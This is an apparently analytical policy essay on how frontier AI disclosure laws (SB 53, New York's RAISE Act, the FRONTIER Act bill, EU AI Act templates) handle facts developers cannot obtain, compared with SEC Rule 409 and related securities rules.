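# Exemptions for Information a Developer Cannot Reasonably Obtain in Frontier AI Disclosures

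## What frontier AI disclosure laws require and how they treat missing facts

Frontier AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish facts about those models or file them with a government office. Companies usually have these facts, but not always. For example, a law might require a company to report how much electricity it used to train a model. If the company rented computers from a cloud provider, the provider might bill by the hour of computer time and not share its meter readings. The company could then make only a rough estimate from the hours it paid for.

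When a company lacks a required fact, a disclosure law can still require it or can excuse the company under certain conditions. A rule that excuses the company because the fact is not reasonably available is a waiver. US securities law has one, Rule 409, and the EU's AI rules allow for a few missing figures, including energy use. The US frontier AI laws do not require energy figures and have no waiver.

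### Models, developers and required items

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build applications on. Because "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating point operations (FLOP).

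The most relevant American texts are California's SB 53, whose disclosure rules are in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code; the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill. All three set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations.

The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, is the company that trained the model or began to train it, and it must make the disclosure. A required item is a single fact that a law or form requires, such as the model's release date. Large developers must disclose more items than small ones. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, SB 53 counts a developer as large if its gross revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. RAISE uses the same figure.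 The threshold in the FRONTIER Act bill is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over the past 36 months.

The compute thresholds in RAISE and the FRONTIER Act bill count the original training run together with any fine-tuning the developer adds to an earlier model. On one reading, a company that builds on another company's model needs that company's compute figure to know whether the law covers it. National Law Review's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum on whether they are covered.

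### Three reasons for a blank entry

A reader cannot tell from a blank entry alone whether the item does not apply to the model, the developer is withholding the fact, or the developer does not have it.

The FRONTIER Act bill would require a developer to disclose each language its model supports, "if any". A model that reads and writes only DNA sequences supports no human language, so "none" is a complete answer. Anyone can check this by trying the model.

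A developer that withholds a fact still has it on file. For example, a developer might test whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, write up the results, and redact the passages that would work as instructions. The public loses some detail for a good reason, but an official can still read the original and decide whether the developer redacted too much. A law on redactions therefore needs to list acceptable reasons and require developers to keep the original.

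A company with no meter readings has no unredacted original to keep, so an official who demands the unredacted version gets the same blank. She can still examine how hard the company looked, including whether it asked the provider, and whether it could have produced a decent estimate. Redaction rules do not address either question.

If a developer may report a secret as something it does not know, it does not have to justify withholding it, and no official reviews that decision. If it writes "none" when it never checked, readers will assume that an untested danger does not exist.

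A developer can also go from not knowing a fact to withholding it. If the cloud provider shares its readings under a confidentiality agreement, the developer now has the fact, and leaving it out becomes withholding. But the redaction clauses in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill protect the developer's own trade secrets and do not mention a supplier's, so a cautious developer might prefer not to receive the readings at all.

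### What developers must disclose, to whom and when

The three American texts closely resemble each other. New York's legislature amended RAISE to bring it closer to SB 53, and the federal bill covers many of the same subjects. All three focus on catastrophic risk, which RAISE and the federal bill define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

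| | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended | FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Website, contact route, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions. Large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under their framework | Same | Much the same ground in eleven items, in machine-readable form |
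| Public, standing | Large developers: a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with a yearly review | Same, but "in detail" | Large developers: a framework, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit |
| To government, on a schedule | Large developers: summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; also a statement of owners and contacts every two years | Same, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; also a yearly statement of owners and contacts |
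| Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty for disclosure failures | $1 million per violation (large developers) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (large developers) | $1 million per violation, with each day a separate violation |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final amendment to RAISE on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register. The state has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes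 effect at the same time as RAISE.

Congress has not changed any of this. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That clause may not survive, because on 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, released an outline under which stricter state laws would stand. Ten days later, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that she had not released the full text. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame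 and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order is not a statute, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2 December 2026) still described states as legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. For now, the state laws govern, and the July bill is evidence of what federal drafters intended.

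The EU AI Act requires four documents from developers of general-purpose models: technical documentation for regulators, documentation for companies that build the model into their own products, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the model's training content.

### Redactions and honest mistakes

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character and justification of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. RAISE repeats the clause almost word for word.

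The FRONTIER Act bill keeps the state laws' requirements that developers justify redactions and retain the unredacted original for five years. It adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to what redactions may protect. Probably more important, it would require the developer to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary, so an official would have it from the start. The state laws leave the original in the developer's files. The Under Secretary could also set standards for the justifications by regulation. If a developer first deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it could postpone the public report as long as the Under Secretary receives the report on time.

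These redaction rules are written for information the developer has. A developer that marked a missing energy figure as "redacted" would have to justify the redaction, which it could not do truthfully, and retain for five years a figure it does not have.

The rules on false statements are more relevant to missing facts. SB 53 forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. The ban does not apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. RAISE has the same ban and exception.

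The federal version covers a wider range of subjects, including everything the transparency report must contain, down to the list of languages. It is narrower in that it applies only to a developer that "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It also has a good-faith exception, which may be meant for estimates, since it is otherwise hard to see how anyone could knowingly say something inaccurate in good faith. For example, the bill requires a developer to report how far it used third parties in assessing its model. A developer could write "about a third of the testing" in good faith while knowing that the true share is almost certainly something else.

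In SB 53 and RAISE, the good-faith exception applies only to the subdivision on false statements, so it gives a developer with incomplete knowledge some protection for what it states. The penalty clauses separately punish a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document". On the face of the text, good faith is not a defense to a charge that the document is incomplete.

### No clause for the fact a developer lacks

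The disclosure provisions of SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act bill have no clause on facts that a developer cannot obtain. The FRONTIER Act bill's drafters were evidently aware that information can be unavailable, because they addressed it in two other places. The bill requires outside assessors to describe any limits on the information they could get. It also uses the phrase "not reasonably available" once, in its section on emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model. A developer may apply to have such an order lifted. If the Secretary refuses and the developer applies again, the Secretary may summarily reject the new application unless it rests in substantial part on facts that are new or were not reasonably available the first time.

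The drafters may have seen little need to exempt information a developer cannot reasonably obtain. Nearly all the items a developer must publish with a new model concern its own choices, such as the release date, the intended uses, and the restrictions it imposed, so it can report them without asking anyone else. Outsiders hold much of the information about training data, but in California a different statute, AB 2013, covers that subject. According to Saxena, it requires developers to publish summaries of that data.

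The wording on risk removes most of the remaining gaps, because large developers must summarise only the assessments they conducted under their framework, along with the results. A developer that never measured some danger has no assessment to summarise, so its report contains no blank and the reader learns nothing about the danger. This omission is lawful unless the developer committed to the assessment in its framework. In that case it has broken its own framework, which both state laws punish.

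Some items depend on other people, though, most clearly ownership. RAISE requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did at any time in the past five years. The federal bill has nearly the same requirement. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the shares, and an investment fund may decline to say who that is. Yet RAISE forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file, with a penalty of $1,000 a day. Under the federal bill, the penalty would be $10,000 a day. If the provision is read literally, one uncooperative investor could put a developer in breach, however diligently the developer had asked. A court or regulator would probably read it less strictly, but nothing in the text supports doing so.

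Incident reports raise the same difficulty under time pressure. New York will ask for the date of the incident on its reporting form, but a developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may not know when the thieves got in. It must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred, which can be well before it knows the details. RAISE lets the developer amend the report later, which solves much of the problem, but the first report will still be incomplete.

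### What a developer can do without a waiver

Reading the item closely will often be enough. A developer can reasonably take "languages supported" to mean the languages it has tested and vouches for, rather than every language in which the model can produce a sentence, which nobody knows. The bill's wording is looser still. It calls for a report that includes "information relating to" each subject, and a statement that the developer does not know something, with the reason, arguably qualifies. SB 53 and RAISE leave less room, because they require a report "containing all of the following".

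A developer can also delay deployment until it obtains the missing fact, because the report is due before or at deployment and the developer chooses that date. This works for a meter reading that a provider could be persuaded to share, but not for a fact that nobody recorded or for an incident report, whose deadline the developer does not control.

This leaves the developer to either estimate the missing fact or admit the gap. An estimate with a real basis, labelled as an estimate, falls well within the good-faith exception. Admitting the gap is at least as honest but carries more legal risk, because the document is then arguably incomplete. SB 53 and RAISE scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, and New York's attorney general may decide not to sue, so a developer that openly explains a trivial gap has little to fear in practice. The federal bill, however, counts each day as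 a new violation, so a 30-day gap could in theory cost $30 million, and the developer would have to rely on a prosecutor's judgment to avoid that penalty.

A law without a waiver also serves the public poorly, because it lacks the conditions that a waiver would impose. A developer that fills a gap with an estimate has no express duty to show how it reached the number, and one that leaves the gap open has no express duty to describe its search for the information.

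Regulators could partly fill this gap. The New York office may adopt rules to implement RAISE "as needed", and it decides the form of the ownership statement. The federal Under Secretary could prescribe formats and procedures for reports. Either power would cover a rule that developers mark an item "unknown" and explain why. A rule excusing the item altogether would have weaker legal support, since under both texts the developer "shall" provide it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) also describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow in its summary of the bill. SB 53's disclosure section gives no agency a comparable power, so in California the legislature would probably have to make the change.

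## The securities rule that excuses unavailable information

A legislature that wanted to add a waiver for unavailable information to an AI disclosure law could start from one that US securities law has had since the 1940s. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must normally file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares or bonds to the public. The SEC's forms ask for many facts about the company's business, finances and owners, including some that other people hold. For example, a form might ask how many shares a large investor controls, but the investor may hold some of them through a family trust and never have told the company.

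Rule 409, titled *Information unknown or not reasonably available* in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what the company is to do in that case. It is two sentences long and contains two conditions. The SEC issued it in June 1947 as part of Regulation C, its general rules for registration statements, and amended it in January 1949, and it is still in force.

### Rule 409, clause by clause

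For every item on the form, the rule's first sentence requires a company to give information "only insofar as it is known or reasonably available". Because of the "or", a company must report facts it already knows and any it could learn with reasonable effort. A company that has never counted its leased warehouses can count them, so it cannot omit the number merely because it does not know it. The rule's second sentence confirms this by allowing an omission only when the information is both unknown and not reasonably available.

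That second sentence gives two grounds for omitting information, and either is enough. The first is that obtaining the information "could involve unreasonable effort or expense". The rule does not define "unreasonable" or specify what the effort should be weighed against. Presumably the importance of the fact counts. A week of work seems unreasonable for finding the opening date of a branch that closed long ago, but reasonable for finding out whether the company owns its main factory. Under the rule, the company makes that judgment, at least at first.

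The other ground is that the information "rests peculiarly within the knowledge" of someone not affiliated with the company. "Peculiarly" suggests that this person is the only practical source. If the family trust's holdings were listed in a public register, the company could not use this ground, even if the investor refused to talk.

The affiliation condition stops a company from leaving awkward facts with a subsidiary and then claiming not to know them. The SEC's *General Rules and Regulations, Trust Indenture Act of 1939*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, define an affiliate as a person who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party. Control means the power to direct management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. The Securities Act definition is nearly the same. An ordinary supply contract does not give that power, so most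 suppliers are unaffiliated. A cloud provider that also owns a large minority stake in an AI developer is a harder case. The SEC's rules for periodic reports, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), let a company disclaim control in doubtful cases if it states the relevant facts.

Neither ground quite fits a fact that nobody ever recorded, because no other person knows it and no amount of money would recover it. A company could argue that an impossible search is an unreasonable one, and the SEC would probably agree, but a new law could avoid the argument by covering this case explicitly.

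A company that has grounds to omit information must still meet two conditions. First, it must give whatever information on the subject it has or can get without unreasonable effort, "together with the sources thereof". So the waiver covers only the missing part of an answer. If an old filing shows that the family trust held four million shares two years ago, the company should report that number and cite the filing.

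The second condition is a written statement, and its content depends on the company's reason for omitting the information. A company that cites the burden of obtaining the information must show that doing so would involve unreasonable effort or expense. "Showing" seems to require more than asserting, perhaps an estimate of the hours or the cost. A company that cites another person's knowledge must indicate that it has no affiliation with that person and state the result of a request for the information. It therefore has to ask, even if it expects a refusal. The request takes only a letter, and occasionally the other person will answer.

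Officials can also check whether a company requested the information more easily than they can check its claim that a search would be too burdensome. A skeptical official can phone the investor and ask whether the company wrote, but an estimate of the search's cost comes from the company's own staff, who know its records far better than any official does.

A company decides for itself whether it qualifies under Rule 409 and files the statement without asking permission. SEC staff can object afterward under Rule 418 (*Supplemental information*), which lets them request more information, such as the letter to the investor, about the company and its registration statement. Rule 409 also sets no deadline for trying again to get the missing information. By contrast, companies sometimes have to add missing facts later to Form 8-K, the SEC's form for sudden events.

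### Two related rules with different wording

The SEC has similar rules under two other statutes. Rule 12b-21 covers registration and periodic reports, such as annual reports, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It is part of a regulation that the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) dates to December 1948. Rule 7a-22, from January 1940, applies under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which requires many bond issuers to appoint a trustee to protect the bondholders.

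| | Rule 409 | Rule 12b-21 | Rule 7a-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must report | What it knows or can reasonably get | Same | What it knows or can get "by reasonable investigation" |
| Grounds for omission | Search "could" be unreasonable, or an unaffiliated person has the fact | Search "would" be unreasonable, or an unaffiliated person has the fact | A reasonable investigation failed |
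| Partial information | Required, with sources | Same | Required; no mention of sources |
| Statement | Why the search would be unreasonable, or no affiliation and the result of a request | Same | The nature of the investigation |
| Information from unaffiliated people | No special provision | No special provision | Company may disclaim responsibility for accuracy |

Read alone, the word "could" in Rule 409 would excuse a company that never found out whether a search would be too expensive. The change to "would" matters less than that suggests, because both rules require the statement to show that unreasonable effort "would" be involved. Still, "would" is the better word to copy because it is stricter. Illinois used it in a state securities rule, the Illinois Administrative Code's *Information Unknown or Not Reasonably Available*, which otherwise repeats the federal text almost word for word.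 A second rule with the same title in the same code drops "peculiarly", which on its face would excuse a fact that the applicant could have looked up elsewhere.

A company that relies on burden under Rule 409 explains why a search would be unreasonable, which it can do without having searched. Under Rule 7a-22, it describes the investigation it made. Officials can check that description against emails, dates and the memories of the people involved, so it is probably the better model for a field in which they do not yet know what a normal search costs. But Rule 7a-22 does not expressly require the company to ask the person who has the fact. A new law could reasonably combine Rule 7a-22's description of the search with Rule 409's request to that person. It would still have to settle how much searching is enough, which the SEC later addressed in far more detail for conflict minerals.

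The disclaimer in Rule 7a-22 would be a poor model for AI disclosures. A developer could pass on a supplier's assurance that a dataset contains no stolen material and disclaim responsibility for it, leaving readers with a reassuring claim that nobody vouches for. Naming the supplier as the source, as Rule 409 requires, helps readers judge how far to trust the claim, and the developer still has a duty to notice if it is implausible.

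The Trust Indenture rules also require a company to write "none" or "inapplicable" where that is the answer. Together with Rule 7a-22, this requirement prevents the confusion over blank entries that can arise under the AI laws.

### Half-truths and false statements

Even when Rule 409 allows a company to omit information, Rule 408 still requires it to add any further material information needed to keep its required statements from misleading readers. Information is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Rule 12b-20 has the same requirement for Exchange Act filings.

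Suppose a mining company has surveyed three of its four mines but cannot reasonably get a survey of the fourth because a war has closed the region. It may omit the fourth mine's reserves. But if it reports the other three mines' reserves as "our reserves" and adds that they are rising, it will mislead readers even if each number is correct. Rule 408 would require the company to add whatever information corrects that impression, such as the fact that the fourth mine used to produce half of the company's ore.

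Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a registration statement that contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or that left out a material fact that was required or necessary to keep the document from misleading. The company is liable even if it made an honest mistake. A fact that Rule 409 allows a company to omit is arguably no longer "required," so the rule probably helps the company defend against a claim that it left out a required fact. The rule does not help if the omission makes another sentence misleading, or if the company's stated reason for the omission is false, such as a claim that it asked the investor for the information when it never did.

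Good faith protects a company less under the securities rules than under the state AI laws. The Trust Indenture rules, for example, do not treat an issuer's statement as fraudulent if the issuer made it in good faith and with a reasonable basis, but this protection covers only a short list of statements, chiefly projections and plans. It does not cover an estimate of a present fact, such as the size of a warehouse. The good-faith exception in SB 53 and RAISE is not limited to projections and plans.

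Rule 408 may be as important to an AI law as the waiver in Rule 409. The state bans on misleading statements mostly concern catastrophic risk, so they would usually not cover a half-truth about another item, such as the languages a model supports. If California added only Rule 409 to SB 53, a developer could legally mislead readers by describing the well-tested part of its model in detail and favorably, while omitting the rest.

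### The climate rules and facts that most companies lack

A waiver that works for occasional gaps may work poorly for an item that most companies cannot complete. The SEC faced such an item when it wrote its climate disclosure rules. Its proposal, *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors* (SEC, 2022), would have required certain companies to report Scope 3 emissions, the greenhouse gases that a company's suppliers and customers emit. A carmaker would have needed figures from steel mills, shipping firms and drivers, most of them unaffiliated with it.

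Rules 409 and 12b-21 apply to required information in general, so by their terms they would have covered a missing Scope 3 figure. The SEC nevertheless dropped the Scope 3 requirement from its final rules of March 2024. *Narrowing the Scope*, an alert from the law firm Vinson & Elkins, reports that the agency cited the potential burdens on companies and doubts about the data's reliability. The general waiver evidently did not resolve these concerns. If thousands of companies had filed statements about unanswered letters to suppliers, investors would have learned little about emissions, and each company would still have paid for the letters.

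The rest of the climate package has never taken effect. According to the SEC's 2024 page for *The Enhancement and Standardization of Climate-Related Disclosures for Investors*, the final version required companies to report climate risks that materially affect their business and to include certain costs of severe weather in their audited accounts. The SEC suspended the rules in April 2024 while the federal Eighth Circuit appeals court considered challenges to them. In March 2025 the SEC voted to stop defending the rules, and that September the court put the case on hold until the agency either reconsidered them or resumed defending them, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

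According to DLA Piper (2026), the challengers, a coalition of state attorneys general and businesses, asked the court on 8 May 2026 to strike the rules down or hear the case. Three weeks later the SEC proposed to rescind the rules, arguing that it had lacked the authority to adopt them and that their costs outweighed their value to investors. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reported that the SEC was still reviewing more than 19,000 comments at the end of August. The rules remained suspended, so companies have never had to use Rule 409 for these items. The episode is therefore evidence about how a regulator chooses items, but not about how well the waiver works.

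California takes a looser approach in its climate law, SB 253, which requires large companies to report emissions. For the first reports, the state's Air Resources Board asks companies that were neither collecting emissions data in December 2024 nor planning to collect it to send an explanatory statement instead, Mondaq reported. Rule 409 would not excuse a company on that ground. The first reports cover only emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, which many companies could estimate from their fuel and electricity bills. The excuse makes sense as a one-time transition because the board chose a past date, so no company can stop collecting data to qualify, but a permanent version would reward companies for keeping poor records.

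The SEC is also reworking much of what public companies must disclose. It appears to be reviewing Regulation S-K, its main list of non-financial disclosure items, line by line, and expects to finish some of its reforms in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). Removing an item that few companies can answer, or that few investors use, removes the need for a waiver for that item. AI legislators could make similar cuts to their disclosure requirements before writing a waiver.

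### A dataset from a broker who will not name its sources

Suppose an AI developer pays a data broker for 40 million documents and trains a frontier model on them. A disclosure law requires the developer to list the sources of its training data and includes a provision copied from Rule 409. The broker will not say where it got the documents.

The developer first has to report what it knows, including the broker's name, the date of the purchase, the number of documents and whatever the broker claimed about them in its sales material. It also has the documents themselves, many of which will contain web addresses, copyright notices or authors' names. A company that trains language models can search 40 million documents for these details and use a model to sort the rest by type. This information is therefore reasonably available to the developer, though it would not have been to a company with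 a room full of paper in 1947.

Suppose this work identifies the origin of 60 percent of the documents. For the other 40 percent, the developer can say that knowledge of their origin rests peculiarly with the broker, with whom it has no affiliation. Its entry would give the breakdown of the 60 percent and explain how the developer produced it. The entry would also say when the developer asked the broker for a list of sources, and that the broker refused because of confidentiality agreements with its own suppliers. A reader would learn much more from this than from a blank entry, including which broker to ask.

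Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the broker had shown the developer its list in confidence, the developer would know the sources and would need a redaction rule instead of Rule 409 to withhold them. If the broker had bought the documents from other brokers and kept no list, it would not know the sources either. The developer would then have to ask further up the chain or show that tracing the documents would cost too much.

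The Exchange Act rules also cover a company that files a report late because an outsider could not supply a required opinion, report or certification. The company must attach a statement, signed by the outsider, that gives the specific reasons. In the 2014 text of the rule, the company gets 15 extra days for an annual report and five for a quarterly one. An AI law could similarly require a developer to attach a refusal signed by the broker. The broker might refuse to sign that too, but a signed refusal is harder to invent than a developer's summary of a phone call.

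An AI law could adopt Rule 409 with few changes, since neither its two grounds nor its two conditions depend on the sale of securities. But the rule fits a data purchase less well than it fits the family trust, because a company often cannot choose its investors, while a developer chooses its broker and negotiates the contract. Rule 409 has no clause on whether the company could have obtained the information earlier, so a developer could buy from the one broker that never names its sources, send the required letter after the purchase, and meet every condition.

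Securities law also gives other parties reason to check a company's claim that information is unavailable. Underwriters, the banks that sell an offering, can be liable under section 11 unless they made a reasonable investigation, so a bank's lawyers will want to see the letter to the family trust. Auditors are liable for the accounts they certify. SEC staff can question a registration statement before the sale, and investors can sue after it. In California, a developer posts its transparency report on its own website without anyone's approval, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act bill is the closest equivalent to these checks, but it would apply only to large developers.

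The two kinds of disclosure also have different readers. An investor who sees that a company cannot identify the owner of 8 percent of its shares can offer a lower price or buy something else, which gives the company a reason to keep searching even where the rule would let it stop. Some of an AI developer's customers can react in the same way. For example, a publisher can refuse to use a model trained on 16 million documents of unknown origin.

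But if those documents include laboratory protocols for growing a dangerous virus, the people at risk may never have bought anything from the developer and so cannot protect themselves by paying less. Learning from a disclosure that the broker refused to answer would not make them any safer. An AI law that borrowed the phrase "unreasonable effort or expense" would therefore need to weigh the developer's effort and expense against the possible harm to outsiders, which the SEC had little reason to consider when it wrote a rule for people buying shares.

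## How EU rules let developers report gaps, and what developers have done

The European Union has no equivalent of Rule 409 that covers every AI disclosure. Its rules for general-purpose models deal with missing information item by item, and one paragraph of official guidance gives broader relief, but only for older models. The dozens of documents developers have published under these rules provide some evidence of what companies do when they can lawfully report a gap.

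The provisions concern two of the four documents the AI Act requires: the technical documentation, which a developer keeps ready for regulators, and the public summary of training content. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both.

### Energy use in the technical documentation

Annex XI to the AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A developer that does not know the energy consumption must still give a figure, but may base it on the computing resources used. A developer that rented computers by the hour, for example, would estimate electricity use from the hours it rented.

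The *Model Documentation Form* goes further and lets some developers give no number. The Form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act. It calls for energy use in megawatt-hours, measured or estimated, to two significant figures. A developer may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate the figure because it lacks "critical information from a compute or hardware provider". It must then disclose what type of information it lacks.

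A developer should rarely qualify for "N/A". The same Form requires it to tell the AI Office how many days of chip time it used, by type of chip, and multiplying that by the chip's rated power gives a rough estimate of energy use. To qualify, a developer would have to lack more basic information, such as which chips it had rented. The Form has no similar exemption for training compute, which the developer must always measure or estimate.

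Unlike Rule 409, the Form does not expressly require the developer to ask the provider for the information. It also does not require the provider to be unaffiliated with the developer. Read literally, it would let a developer enter "N/A" because its parent company, which runs the data center, had not passed on the readings. The AI Office would probably object, but it would have to argue for a restriction that the Form does not state.

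"N/A" is also a poor choice of abbreviation because in the energy entry it means that the developer does not know, while elsewhere in the Form it means that an item does not apply, as when a developer offers its model only over the internet and customers need no special hardware. A careful reader can tell which meaning applies from the note on missing information, but an official who copied only the entries into a spreadsheet would lose the difference.

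### The training content summary

Developers must write the public summary on a template, which the AI Office issued in July 2025 with guidance on completing it. The template, published in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), avoids many gaps by requiring little detail. For the amount of training text, a developer ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, so a developer with very poor records could still tick the right box.

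The dataset from the secretive broker would cause no gap either. The developer would tick "yes" for private datasets from third parties and describe the documents in general terms, such as their languages and whether they included personal data. It would have to name the dataset only if the dataset was publicly known, and it would never have to trace the broker's sources. The Commission says these limited requirements protect trade secrets. They also mean the developer doesn't have to report the one fact it could not obtain, but the public learns much less than it would from the entry Rule 409 would require.

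The template treats upstream models in a similar way. A developer that modifies another company's model describes only the data it added, names the original model, and links to that model's summary if there is one, so it doesn't need to know what the other company trained on. If the original model reached the market before August 2025, its summary may not appear until August 2027. Until then, readers may have no account of most of the data behind the new model.

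A few items explicitly allow for missing information. If a developer used a large public dataset and cannot link to it, it must describe the dataset and either give approximate start and end dates for its collection or write "not known". This is reasonable because someone else compiled the dataset, perhaps years ago. A developer that trained on the outputs of an AI model not available on the market must describe that model's training data "if known". Developers must describe regional or demographic characteristics of their data only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

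"Not known" is better for readers than "if known" because it shows them that information is missing. A developer that relies on "if known" can omit the description without comment, so readers cannot tell whether it did not know or did not bother. Neither phrase requires the developer to say how hard it looked for the information.

The template makes no such allowance for data that the developer itself collected from the web, presumably because a company that runs crawlers (programs that copy web pages) has the logs. The developer must name its crawlers, give the months they ran, and list the internet domains that supplied the most content. For a large company, the list covers the top 10 percent of domains. Small and medium-sized companies may list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

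### The exception for models marketed before August 2025

Paragraph 33 of the notice is the closest EU equivalent to a general waiver. It applies to models that developers placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose summaries are due by 2 August 2027. A developer that cannot provide some of the information "despite their best efforts", because it is unavailable or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve, should clearly state and justify the gap in the summary.

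The two grounds resemble Rule 409's, but they fit AI data better because "not available" covers a fact that nobody ever recorded, which Rule 409 covers only on a strained reading. "Best efforts" sounds more demanding than "reasonable" effort, although the reference to disproportionate burden brings the standard closer to what is reasonable. Paragraph 33 requires less in writing than Rule 409, with no mention of a request to the person who has the fact or of sources for partial information.

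The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the paragraph twice in nearly the same words and gives no example of an adequate justification. The template has no field for a justification either. A footnote in the notice directs developers to the boxes for additional comments, but the template labels these as optional, so a developer could easily overlook the duty to justify a gap.

The table ranks the provisions by how hard they make it to leave a fact out, starting with the strictest.

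| Provision | What the developer may omit | What it must do | Who can see the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI | A measurement of energy use | Estimate energy use from computing resources | Regulators, on request |
| Model Documentation Form | Any figure for energy use | Be unable to estimate for lack of a provider's information; name the type of information | Regulators, on request |
| Paragraph 33 | Any part of the summary, for models marketed before 2 August 2025 | Use best efforts; state and justify the gap | Everyone |
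| "Not known" | Collection dates of a large public dataset that has no link | Write "not known" | Everyone |
| "If known", "readily available", "practicable" | Certain descriptions of data | Nothing further | Possibly no one |

The order of the second and third rows is debatable. Few developers could qualify for the Form's "N/A", but any that did would have little to explain. Paragraph 33 covers far more developers and facts, but it requires developers to use best efforts and justify the gap publicly.

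Annex XI seems to require a figure in every case, while the Form allows "N/A". The Annex is law, and the Form, as part of a voluntary code, cannot amend it. A developer that enters "N/A" is therefore relying on the AI Office to accept the interpretation of the Act in its own code.

### Why newer models get no general relief

The Commission does not explain in its notice why paragraph 33 stops at August 2025, but the likely reason is that developers had little warning before then. The template appeared on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. A company that crawled the web in 2022 could not have known that it would need to rank domains by volume, and it may have deleted the raw pages after filtering them. A company starting a crawl today knows what it will have to report, so it can keep the logs and write the template's questions into its contracts with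 data suppliers.

A permanent waiver would therefore mostly reward poor record-keeping, just as California's excuse for missing emissions data would if it were permanent. A developer can also delay a new model's release until the summary is complete.

But paragraph 33 ties the cutoff to the wrong date. It uses the date the model went on the market, although whether a developer has good records depends on when it collected the data. The developer of a model that went on the market on 3 August 2025 gets no relief, even though the training data was collected before the template was final. Developers also reuse old data. In the data summary for its Phi-4 language model, Microsoft (2025) describes the training data as an extension of what it used for Phi-3, an earlier model. A company that has lost its records of a 2021 crawl will still lack them when it trains a model on the same pages in 2027.

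A cutoff based on when data was collected would fit the reason for the relief better, but the AI Office would find it harder to enforce, because only the developer knows when it gathered a particular set of pages, while anyone can check when a model went on sale. The developer would also be tempted to give doubtful data an early date.

For now, if the developer of a newer model lacks a required fact, it can only explain the gap in a comments box and hope that the AI Office asks for a correction before considering a fine. Paragraph 25 of the notice, which requires good faith and accuracy, does not help much because the flexibility it mentions for facts that are not "practicable to obtain" applies only in the sections of the template that provide for it.

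### Measuring the quality of summaries

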